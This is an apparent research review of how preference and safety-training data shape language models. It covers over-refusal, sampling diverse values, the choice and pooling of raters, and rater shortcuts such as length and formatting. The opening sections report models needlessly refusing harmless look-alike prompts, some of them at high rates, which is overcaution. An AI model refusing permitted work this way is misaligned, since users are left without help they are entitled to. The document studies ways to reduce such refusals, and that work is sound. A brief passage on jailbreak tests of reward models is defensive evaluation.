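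In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the problem by using supervised fine-tuning to train three small open models on a realistic mixture of 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to over 90% of harmful prompts but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled them. Both rates rose during training. The smallest model's probability of refusing even "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" briefly reached about 10%.

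Their explanation starts from how one training step on a prompt x changes the response to another prompt x′:

change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how far the two prompts depend on the same weights. The researchers compute the gradient of the model's output scores for each prompt, which shows how changing each weight would change those scores, and multiply the two gradients together. If the same weights drive both sets of scores, K is large, and a refusal learned for x spreads to x′. On samples of 25 prompts of each kind, K between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high throughout ordinary fine-tuning, which evidently doesn't teach the model to separate the two kinds.

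Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, made the look-alikes from the training data by having GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open it "legally and securely". They then tuned a Llama 3 model whose safety training had already been removed. The model refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts before tuning and all of them after tuning on harmful prompts alone. When benign data carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71%. With the same weighting, it refused a much vaguer version, about safely obtaining documents from an office, 45% of the time.

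The obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a standard open dataset, with 248 harmless prompts derived from the harmful ones, and found that the choice of prompts mattered far more than their number.

| Test of the Llama 3 model | Before safety tuning | With about 22,000 general prompts | With 248 matched prompts |
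|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Difficult look-alikes refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Refusing 96% of school maths problems is an extreme case, and Lu and colleagues' mixture did far less damage. The refusals were also counted by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misclassify an answer. The paper's own figures contradict its claim that the method brings refusals below the starting level. Still, the difference between the last two columns is very large, and the matched set was about ninety times smaller. Training on the matched set did make the model somewhat less safe, as it answered 8.0% of harmful requests, compared with 1.4% after training on the general prompts.

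Each harmless look-alike has to match its harmful prompt closely. When Xue and colleagues trained on looser rewrites that could drop one detail of the original, the refusal rate on everyday requests rose from 21% to 55%, about as bad as with the general prompts. This may explain a weaker result from Lu and colleagues, who added look-alikes from XSTest that nobody had written as counterparts to the harmful prompts in their mixture. On OR-Bench, a separate look-alike test, the share of prompts answered rose from 34% to 53% for Qwen2.5 7B, stayed at 59% for Llama 3 8B, and fell from 72% to 69% for the smallest model. Larger collections now exist, such as *FalseReject* (2025), with 16,000 look-alikes in 44 categories, but a developer would probably still do well to write counterparts to the particular harmful prompts in the dataset.

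Most of these experiments train models to imitate fixed answers, not to learn from pairs. The closest to RLHF is a test in which Xue and colleagues used a rule-based reward for harmless behaviour, with a KL penalty. The model still refused 98.5% of difficult look-alikes when trained with general prompts and 57.1% when trained with matched ones. But it refused no maths problems and hardly any more everyday requests than before, so reinforcement learning kept the excess refusals closer to the sensitive topics than imitation did. In a preference dataset, the matched examples would be pairs in which a useful answer to a look-alike is preferred to a refusal. Without them, refusals win every comparison in which the prompt has alarming wording.

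The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) kept the prompts fixed and changed only the responses, using 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts when each safety response began with a stock apology followed by an explanation of the danger. It answered 71% when the apology was deleted and the explanation kept, and 80% when the explanations named the specific act. Just moving the apology to the end raised the figure from 39% to 60%. The model seems to associate the apology with surface wording that the harmful prompts share, because the same apology follows all of them, whereas each explanation has to refer to a particular harm, such as counterfeiting. Compliance with one of the two sets of harmful requests also rose, from 2% to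 between 5% and 6%.

Newer models still refuse harmless prompts. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models that were better at refusing harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless borderline ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless prompts. On average, models needlessly refused 16.3% of questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history or politics, compared with 3.3% of those that touched on illegal activities. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found refusals of harmless prompts in every combination of model and language it tested, across English and five other languages. Neither study can trace the refusals to particular training prompts, because the developers don't publish them.

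### More prompts or more responses

Each judgement costs money, so a developer has to choose between asking about more prompts and asking about more responses to each. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, put the cost of one human-labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than twenty people worked on the labels for about nine months.

In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared using more prompts with using more responses per prompt, keeping the total number of responses fixed. At the largest total, they arranged 48,000 responses from HH-RLHF and its extensions as 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three, or 12,000 with four. They tuned LLaMA 7B on each arrangement with a method that learns from whole rankings, and a separate reward model scored the results at 55.2,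 55.9 and 57.5. The scores for the much smaller OPT 1.3B were 53.8, 54.7 and 55.3. GPT-4 as judge also favoured fewer prompts with more responses.

The result made sense for 2024, but the comparison favoured extra responses more than it appears to. The budget was measured in responses, while models train on comparisons between them. Two responses make one pair and four make six, so the third arrangement contained 72,000 possible pairs, compared with 24,000 in the first. The extra responses also came from two other models, Curie and Alpaca, so longer rankings drew on more models. A reward model ordered the extended rankings without human judgement.

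The training and test prompts all came from HH-RLHF, so the experiment can show that the twenty-thousandth similar prompt adds little, but not what happens when a whole kind of request is missing. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, 248 prompts of the right kind made a very large difference. The finding that more similar prompts add little is therefore better read as advice for a dataset that already covers its intended uses.

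Later work studied which prompts to use rather than how many, and the results disagree. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks prompts by how much a reward model's preferences vary between pairs of responses. Training with DPO on human-labelled pairs from only the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave a better model than training on all of them, and the full-data run performed best partway through, after about 64% of the data. *AIR* (2025) scored several responses to each prompt from 0 to 9 and found that DPO worked better on prompts whose responses had similar scores.

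The two papers measure spread differently, which may explain the conflict. A wide spread can mean that a prompt brings out a preference worth learning, or only that one of the models failed at it. Pan and colleagues found that worse rejected responses add little, which suggests that prompts of the second kind would not be very useful. Nobody has settled the matter with a direct comparison, so filtering prompts by spread without a trial would be unwise.

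When a prompt has many responses, the conventional method pairs the highest-scoring one, as chosen, with the lowest-scoring one, as rejected. According to *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), this works less well as the number of samples grows. The study treated the scores for each prompt as a bell curve, marked seven positions along it, and built a DPO dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings. Training worked best when the rejected response lay about two standard deviations below the mean. The worst of five responses lies on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 lies 2.7 below, so the conventional method moves past the best position as more responses are generated. Choosing the rejected response at that position instead let performance keep improving with more samples.

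Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to Skywork's initial dataset barely improved the reward model, whereas adding curated pairs kept improving it.

### What people choose and what models write

All of this assumes that a larger set of candidate responses contains something new. Before building Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption by checking whether models' responses differ in the ways that people's preferences do.

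To measure values, they used the two main dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey. The first runs from *traditional* values, which stress religion, family ties and respect for authority, to *secular-rational* values, which put reason, individual choice and social change first. The second runs from *survival* values, which stress economic and physical security, to *self-expression* values, which stress autonomy, diversity and a say in decisions.

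The team wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for gift ideas for a five-year-old niece. For each prompt, they had Llama 3.3 70B generate responses that leaned toward different values, then picked three by hand: one for each end of a value dimension and a balanced one between them. The fourth response in each set was Llama's default answer. About 70% of the sets varied along one of the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. The others varied in their view of gender roles or in how far they put the individual before the group.

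The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples meant to represent each country. Each of the 15,000 participants saw 20 of the prompts and chose one response to each. Secular-rational and self-expressive choices scored 1, balanced choices 0.5, and traditional and survival-oriented choices 0. A person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices. Scores clustered around the middle, but every country had substantial numbers of people with each combination of high and low scores on the two dimensions. The five countries had similar distributions. On everyday requests, most of the variation was between people in the same country, so a single setting for each country would miss it.

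Then 21 models, commercial and open, answered the same prompts twenty times each. GPT-4o scored every answer against the balanced response, using the same scale. In English, nearly all of each model's scores fell in the secular-rational, self-expression quadrant. In the survey, 41% of the human preference scores were at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions.

The 41% is the share of people inside the region that the models occupy, but the other 59% don't necessarily dislike what chatbots write. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of Llama's default response, which participants picked 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular or self-expressive, which gave that side two of the four options. When the default was included, preferences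 shifted towards self-expression and stayed balanced between traditional and secular, and a sizeable group remained on the survival side. Although the models are much more alike than people are, many people prefer the models' usual answer.

The language of the prompt made some difference. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models' responses expressed mostly the same values, with slightly more variation, while in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's introduction to a paper on Wikipedia praised civic engagement and inclusivity when the prompt was in English, but focused on free access and time saved when it was in Hindi.

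### Why drawing more responses is a poor remedy

On average across the models, a set of four ordinary samples included at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented response 30% of the time.

If each response is traditional with probability p, and the draws are independent, the chance that n of them include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.04 and n = 4, the chance of drawing at least one traditional response is 15%, which matches the measured figure. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 74 draws. For survival-oriented responses, p is about 0.085, and reaching 95% takes 34 draws. No rater will read 74 responses to a request for gift ideas. A developer could generate them all and show the rater only a few, but some other process would then have to find the three or so traditional ones, which requires a way to recognise them.

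Even 74 is too low, because the calculation assumes that every prompt has the same p. If 15% of prompts always brought out a traditional response and the others never did, the average for four draws would be the same, but extra draws would not raise it. Real prompts lie somewhere between these two cases.

The usual ways of adding variety to responses don't help much. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word, had no consistent effect on the range of values expressed, since a model can phrase the same advice in many ways. With ordinary sampling, GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times with "Of course!" and a question about what was on the user's mind. Using more models also adds little variety if they all favour the same values.

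Zhang and colleagues instead used *negatively correlated sampling*, in which having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this with a single instruction that asked one model for four responses "that represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%. If each independently sampled response had a 4% chance of being traditional, it would take 23 draws to reach 60%. The models could evidently write such responses but seldom did so by default.

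### What the varied responses did for training

To see whether this matters after training, the team built three datasets from the opening prompts of PRISM's conversations, with 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B wrote four independent responses to each prompt. The second kept PRISM's original responses from 21 models. In the third, Llama wrote four varied responses together. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always chose the response closest to one assigned kind of value, such as traditional values.

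They then tried four ways of teaching a model that preference. Prompt-steering puts ten examples of preferred responses in the model's instructions without changing its weights. The other three were supervised fine-tuning alone, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. The same GPT-4o judge supplied GRPO's reward. The scores below show how often that judge found the adapted Llama 3.3 70B closer to the assigned value than the original model, so 50% means no change. Each cell gives the results for one model's independent responses, the 21 models' responses, and the varied responses, in that order.

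| Method | Traditional values | Survival values |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-steering | 50.5%, 51.6%, 58.5% | 43.3%, 52.3%, 53.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.2%, 54.1%, 70.8% | 52.2%, 60.0%, 78.4% |
| DPO | 49.8%, 52.9%, 81.6% | 58.1%, 60.0%, 85.2% |
| GRPO | 61.6%, 58.9%, 79.4% | 57.3%, 62.2%, 88.4% |

One model asked for varied responses was a far better source of responses to compare than 21 models sampled in the ordinary way. Across two model sizes, four values and four methods, the varied responses beat the 21-model set in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was prompt-steering the smaller model towards survival values. Gains were smaller for secular-rational values, where the fine-tuned models reached only 55–70%, perhaps because the original model was already close to the secular-rational end of the scale.

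GRPO's results on ordinary data were weak even though it uses freshly generated responses that the judge scores directly. If all four responses in a group are equally secular, they earn similar rewards, which provide little signal for the update. Supervised fine-tuning on varied responses avoids this problem by making the rare kind of response more common before reinforcement learning begins.

The GRPO comparison is flawed because β sometimes differed between datasets. Models trained on ordinary data tended to collapse into refusals, or into answering "no" to almost everything, and the researchers prevented this by raising β. In several cases they used β = 0.4 for the ordinary datasets and 0.1 or less for the varied one, which left the model trained on varied data freer to change. The varied dataset still did better where β was the same. For traditional values in the smaller model, at β =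 0.1, the win rate was 51% with one model's independent responses and 83% with varied ones. The DPO comparisons give cleaner evidence because each used a single β for all three datasets.

### When variety becomes caricature

GPT-4o both labelled the pairs and evaluated the results. Zhang and colleagues defend this choice by saying that they wanted to know whether a preference can be learned at all, and that any consistent judge would do for that. On 120 comparisons that they labelled by hand, GPT-4o matched their labels 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. Their argument holds for the finding that ordinary sampling fails, because a method that can't learn even the judge's preferences is unlikely to learn people's. It gives weaker support to the finding that varied sampling succeeds, because no human in that experiment assessed whether the adapted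 models had become more agreeable to use.

Each value dimension combines several things. The judge's instructions describe survival values as stressing security, but also link them to an ethnocentric outlook and "low levels of trust and tolerance". A model could therefore win by giving prudent advice about savings or by sounding suspicious of foreigners, and someone who wants the first may be appalled by the second. Relatedly, Zhang and colleagues call their positive result the weaker of the two because they tested only these dimensions, and people differ in many others.

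A model told to represent diverse values may write as if it were a person who holds them. When asked for varied replies to the procrastinating user, Llama began one with "As someone who values productivity, I have to ask". The instructions for Community Alignment had to forbid openings like this. The replies can also be too similar. When Qwen2.5 72B was asked for four diverse replies, all four cheerfully agreed to chat.

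Caricatured responses can make preference labels misleading. If the only traditional response in a set is stiff or preachy, a religious user may well reject it because of the writing, and the pair will then count against traditional values. This might partly explain why the default response was popular in the survey, since Llama wrote the other three on instruction. The survey can't separate this effect from a real preference for the default's values.

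Early in the same project, about 200 people in each country read sets of prepared responses and, if none suited them, described the one they would have wanted. They also wrote their own preferred responses to four more prompts. The team used these answers to decide which value dimensions to study. Researchers could also use such answers to check whether a model's version of a traditional reply resembles what a traditional person would write, though collecting them costs far more than adding a line to a prompt.

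## Choosing whose judgements to collect

Once the candidate responses are ready, a developer has to decide how many raters to hire, which populations to recruit them from, how many of them will judge each pair, and whether to record who gave each label. The last two decisions limit what anyone can learn from the data later.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) set out to compare different kinds of rater. HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from NVIDIA, had three to five raters for every pair, but its public release was unsuitable because it contained only combined scores and left out the pairs on which raters disagreed most. MultiPref, another open dataset, allowed the comparison. Each of its 10,461 pairs has labels from two crowd workers and two screened experts, and the files identify the rater behind each label.

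| What the developer keeps | What it makes possible | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One label per pair, no identities | Training one pooled model | Whether anyone would have disagreed |
| One label per pair, with rater profiles (PRISM) | Comparing groups of raters | Whether two people differ over the same pair |
| Several raters per pair, with identities (MultiPref) | Finding split pairs and estimating each rater's leanings | How much of a split is error |
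| A second judgement from the same rater | Measuring how steady a person's choices are | Whether a steady rater understood the task |

### How the choice of raters changed the winner in PRISM

PRISM links each rating to a detailed profile of the participant who gave it. Participants first answered a survey about their background, their values and how an AI model should behave. They then held about six conversations, split evenly among subjects of any kind, subjects that mattered to them, and subjects people around them argue about. Up to four of the 21 models answered the opening message, the participant scored each answer, and the highest-scoring model continued the conversation. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so paying them all cost roughly £15,000. Census-matched samples were available only for the UK and the US.

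Kirk and colleagues first used the data to check whether different people ask about different things, and found that to some extent they do. For example, older participants asked more about elections and travel. But people with very different backgrounds also asked the same questions. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked versions of "Does God exist?", but their preferences differed.

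The second case study ranked the models. Google's PaLM 2 came second overall but dropped four places among US participants. Llama 7B dropped seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B climbed seven among those from Africa. Random groups of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings, so some of these regional shifts may be due to chance.

In the third study, a small group chose its favourite model and the researchers measured how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 10 picked a worse model more often than groups of 100. A hundred US men chose a model that suited the population less well than the one chosen by a representative sample of the same size. A hundred white Americans chose a model that was slightly better for the population on average but worse for non-white people. The most popular model in the US was the participant's first choice only 45% of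 the times it appeared among the opening answers.

These studies used people's judgements to choose between finished models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of raters also matters in training. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany and used DPO to tune seven open models on the feedback of one group at a time. Models tuned on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives'. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses, so the size of these gaps depends partly on how it rates toxicity and emotional awareness.

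### What pooling does to disagreement

Suppose 60% of raters value response A at 1 and response B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. Everyone labels honestly, so A wins 60% of the comparisons. The average values are

A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
B: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94

The majority hardly cares which response it gets and the minority cares a great deal, but the labels don't record the strength of these preferences. A reward model fitted to the labels scores A 0.41 above B. As in the earlier example of lists and prose, tuning at β = 0.1 would take a model that gives A and B equally often to one that gives A 98% of the time, and the average value would drop from 0.77 to 0.61.

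*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. In this section, the hidden context is the group the rater belongs to. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot leave out information that poorer students need.

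They prove that a pooled reward model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average win rate:

Borda count of a = average, over the other responses b, of P(a beats b)

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally common pairs and a reward model that can give any response any score. The Borda count is a majority vote when there are only two responses, but with more, the ranking of A and B can depend on the other responses in the candidate set. If a response C that everyone values at 0.5 is added, the average win rates are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, and B's fitted score is 0.31 above A's. People's preferences between A and B haven't changed, and A still wins 60% of their direct comparisons.

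Raters can also gain by lying. If the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would rank first again.

A better algorithm can't solve the basic problem, because comparisons alone do not contain enough information. If the minority valued A at 0.95 instead of 0, they would still prefer B and the labels would still split 60 to 40. But A's average value would rise to 0.98, overtaking B's. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every method that learns only from comparisons fails in some case like this.

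Numerical ratings can recover the average only if one person's 80 means the same as another's. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this is doubtful for PRISM's slider. Ratings also give more influence to people with extreme views, which would help the students who need grants, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous in other cases.

Pooling is harmless if everyone ranks the responses in the same order. It is also harmless for ranking by average value if people's departures from the average behave like random error, meaning that they are independent from one response to the next, follow the same distribution for each response, and can differ by small amounts. In the example, the departures are +0.4 and −0.6 for A but only −0.04 and +0.06 for B, so the distributions differ. The departures are also not independent, because the people who dislike A like B.

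The hidden context can also be the criterion raters applied, rather than their identity. Raters of HH-RLHF judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on the combined data isn't given the criterion for each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the one trained on harmlessness labels and 25% for the one trained on both. Merging datasets whose raters wanted different things can cause the same problem.

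Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests hidden context, and a cautious developer can use the low end of the range as the reward in training. In the better of two versions, this reduced the figure from 25% to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

### How repeated ratings separate noise from disagreement

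Adding raters reduces the effect of random error but doesn't resolve a real difference of opinion. If opinion is split 60–40, a larger sample only estimates that split more precisely. A developer therefore needs to know whether raters disagree because of error or opinion, but an even split on one pair of responses could come from either.

Asking the same people again distinguishes the two cases. If everyone chose at random, a rater will repeat their first choice half the time. If half the raters always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, they will repeat it every time. Two different raters agree half the time in both cases. More generally, let p be a rater's chance of picking A, which may vary from person to person. Then

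P(same rater agrees with themselves) − P(two different raters agree) = 2 × variance of p

The difference is zero when disagreement is pure noise and reaches its maximum, 0.5, when completely steady raters split evenly. The formula assumes that a rater's two judgements are independent, so the second should come late enough for the rater to have forgotten the first.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days. They preferred the same response in 74% of the comparisons they had first marked "much better", but in only 59% of those they had marked "slightly better". Ten people are too few to give a general rate, but weak preferences are evidently much less reliable. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences.

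Consistent judgements aren't necessarily valid. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, comforting. Both would pass a repeat test, but they disagree about what the instructions mean, and clearer instructions might remove that disagreement.

### How much of the disagreement is real

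In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and found that raters diverged on 24% of its pairs, compared with 39% of the pairs in MultiPref. These figures exclude cases where every rater had at most a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and traced over 75% of the disagreements to causes such as length, style or an ambiguous prompt. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases, and errors in the responses to only 14%.

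This suggests that real disagreement is common, but the method probably overstates how common. When two responses differ in length, length is always a possible reason for the disagreement, even if one rater clicked the wrong button. Only repeat judgements from the same raters could show that their preferences were stable.

Jha's comparison of experts and crowd workers has a similar weakness. On the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. If all raters had the same preferences but each independently picked the better response only 82% of the time, the groups would still choose opposite winners in about 9% of such cases, ignoring ties. A rater like that would repeat their own choice 70% of the time, which is close to the rate among the ten returning participants. The 9.2% is therefore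 weak evidence that experts and crowd workers want different things.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels express no preference. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request with the same meaning. Across PRISM, though, scores differed by 15 points or more for only 20% of the repeated or nearly repeated items that the researchers examined.

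They also found that removing the least consistent PluriHarms raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters judged prompts to be more harmful. The rating scale could explain some of this difference, since a person who gives 100 to everything alarming will look consistent. Filtering by consistency may therefore favour strict raters over careful ones.

Tracking how raters read may be a cheaper source of evidence than repeat sessions. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used a mouse-tracking display to record raters' reading and found that re-reading was associated with agreement, and long, looping reading paths with disagreement.

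Some disagreement may exist only because raters have to pick one winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. A question about the year of independence, for instance, can have two good answers, 1957 for Malaya and 1963 for Malaysia. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses won majority approval. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce the same result on about 80% of prompts. The finding shows that choosing one winner discards acceptable answers, but not that those answers reflect distinct cultural views.

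### What it costs to serve people who disagree

In the 60/40 example, the average value is 0.6 if the model always gives A, 0.94 if it always gives B, 0.74 if it picks at random in proportion to the votes, and 1 if each group gets its favourite. Always giving B instead of A therefore avoids most of the loss. Using a separate model for each group would add only another 0.06, though it would add more if both groups felt strongly.

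Representative samples stop a narrow group from choosing for everybody, and PRISM suggests that even 100 people are much better than 10. But if the population prefers answer A by 60–40, a perfectly representative sample will still split 60–40.

*Keeping every rating* requires no further ratings once several people have judged each response. Ali and colleagues found that this reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for majority voting. The larger number of training examples doesn't fully explain the gain, because averaging the ratings achieved 0.229 with one label per response, the same number as majority voting. Keeping only unanimous ratings achieved 0.039, but raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, so little data remained. The test measured toxicity, and a less toxic model may still serve a minority badly. Keeping all the labels also isn't enough to make an ordinary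 reward model reflect disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that such a model still clearly favoured one response in pairs that had divided the raters.

*One model per group* needs enough data from each group and a way to tell which group each user belongs to. It also assumes that members of a group agree. In Ali and colleagues' toxicity ratings, agreement within groups was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five-country survey likewise found that most of the variation in values was within countries.

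*Matching the spread of opinion* means training a model to give each answer as often as people do. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model this way on US opinion polls, and its answers also became closer to people's on questions that were not in the training data. This is useful for simulating a survey, but someone who asks the model for advice gets one view picked at random, with common views more likely. A version trained on game show answers lost some of its creative ability.

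*Per-rater bias terms* keep a single model and estimate how far each rater leans towards a named trait. In *BA-DPO* (2026), Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi add one number per rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater k picks A) = σ( s(A) − s(B) + θₖ × (δ(A) − δ(B)) )

Here δ is 1 if a response has the trait, such as formatting with headings and lists, and 0 if it doesn't. A rater with θ = 1 would pick a formatted response over an otherwise equal unformatted one 73% of the time. Training estimates θ alongside the model, so a rater's choice changes the model less when the rater's leaning already explains it.

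Developers can tell from the votes that one rater likes formatting more than another, provided that shared comparisons link the raters, which they don't in PRISM. But they can't tell how much of the raters' shared liking for formatting is bias, because the labels would look the same if formatted answers really were better. Developers therefore have to decide for themselves how much formatting the model should use, either by keeping it as common as it was in the reference model or by setting a target.

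Ferrara and colleagues tested BA-DPO on responses signed with names that suggested a gender and a race, labelled by 60 simulated raters with known biases. Ordinary DPO raised the chance of the favoured kind of name from 50% to 96%, and BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that shift. With MultiPref's real raters, BA-DPO removed about half of the increase in response length. Training the extra numbers takes almost no compute, but the developer must keep rater identities and name every trait in advance. When the researchers named only one of the two signature traits, the model kept the other bias.

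*Culturally weighted reward models* adapt a general reward model to one country. The method in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) starts with the country's pairs in PRISM and discards those where the general model already agrees with the raters. It then gives less weight to the pairs where the general model disagrees most strongly. In the simplest setting, a pair has a weight of 0.37 if the general model scores the raters' choice 1 point below the alternative, and 0.05 if it scores it 3 points below. The table shows average accuracy for seven countries with the smaller of two reward models. The general model alone scored 58.6% on all pairs.

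| Training on the country's pairs | All test pairs | Distinctive pairs, where the general model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filtering alone | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| The same, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Filtering alone produced a model that exaggerated the country's differences, and its overall accuracy was worse than guessing. The version with the best overall accuracy learned hardly more of the distinctive preferences than ordinary fine-tuning did. Filtering and weighting with the original settings looks like the best compromise, though it improved overall accuracy by less than one point over ordinary fine-tuning.

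### When a group's preferences are prejudiced

Training a model on each group's own preferences can entrench prejudice. If a group's raters reward contempt for outsiders, a model tuned faithfully on their labels will express that contempt, and users may meet fewer views that challenge their own. Kirk and colleagues accept that some preferences may not be legitimate guides to behaviour, because they conflict with other people's interests or with the rater's own.

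Oh and colleagues respond by reducing the weight of preferences that depart sharply from the general model. This restrains some prejudice, but the reduction depends on how unusual a preference is rather than how harmful it is, so a minority's well-founded objection to a mainstream view would lose weight just as a slur would. The general model also reflects the preferences of the people who labelled its data.

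Another reply is that pooling offers no protection. In the experiment with signed responses, a bias that most raters shared dominated the single pooled model. Ali and colleagues add that including more people's judgements needn't make a model less safe, since keeping dissenting ratings reduced toxicity more than majority voting did. But they also found that tuning on some groups' feedback produced more toxic models than tuning on others'.

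The objection is therefore strongest when a developer uses a group's labels without limits. A developer could apply the same rules against demeaning people to every version of a model and let groups differ on matters such as tone, religion or family advice. Someone would still have to choose those rules. Kirk and colleagues recommend publishing the disagreements before anyone combines the judgements.

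### AI models as raters

AI raters save most of the cost of labelling, and an early comparison suggested that their labels might also produce better models. In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) used DPO to tune a seven-billion-parameter model on labels from either GPT-4 Turbo or people. The model tuned on AI labels scored 6.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked by GPT-4, and the model tuned on human labels scored 6.72. Three human judges also preferred the model tuned on AI labels, by 63 wins to 46 with 51 ties.

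The experiment is weak evidence about whose labels are better, because its test doesn't separate real labels from random ones. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in half of GPT-4 Turbo's pairs, which leaves no information about which response was better, the model scored 7.08. With a different training method, IPO, the human labels did better, and adjusting β for DPO on human labels raised the score to 7.18.

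An AI rater's preferences come from its training, and so partly from the people whose feedback shaped it. Jha compared three open models with MultiPref's human raters, and all three agreed with the crowd workers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. Jha suggests that the models' developers may have trained them on crowd workers' labels, but could not check. The models also reversed their verdicts on 24–45% of pairs when the two responses swapped places, so a developer who uses them should always show them each pair in both orders.

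An AI rater's score can change when it scores the same question again, even if the order stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 55% of the variation in such scores reflected differences between questions, while the other 45% was noise from repeated scoring. If the errors are independent, averaging ten scores would raise the 55% to about 93%, but the average would still reflect only one rater's preferences.

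## Checking whether labels reward length, formatting or flattery

If raters tend to pick the longer response, length becomes a *shortcut feature*, a surface trait that predicts the label but doesn't make a response good. Developers can look for shortcuts by counting how often raters chose the response with more of a given trait. They can also build pairs of responses that differ only in that trait and compare the reward model's choices with people's.

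### Counting the pairs where only one response has the trait

Only pairs that differ in a trait can reveal a preference about it, so the figure to calculate is

win share = (pairs where only the chosen response has the trait) / (pairs where exactly one response has it)

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) counted how often the preferred response was the one with a given feature, using 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, the training data of many leading open reward models. When only one response in a pair had the feature, it was preferred 65.5% of the time for list formatting and 54.4% of the time for technical jargon.

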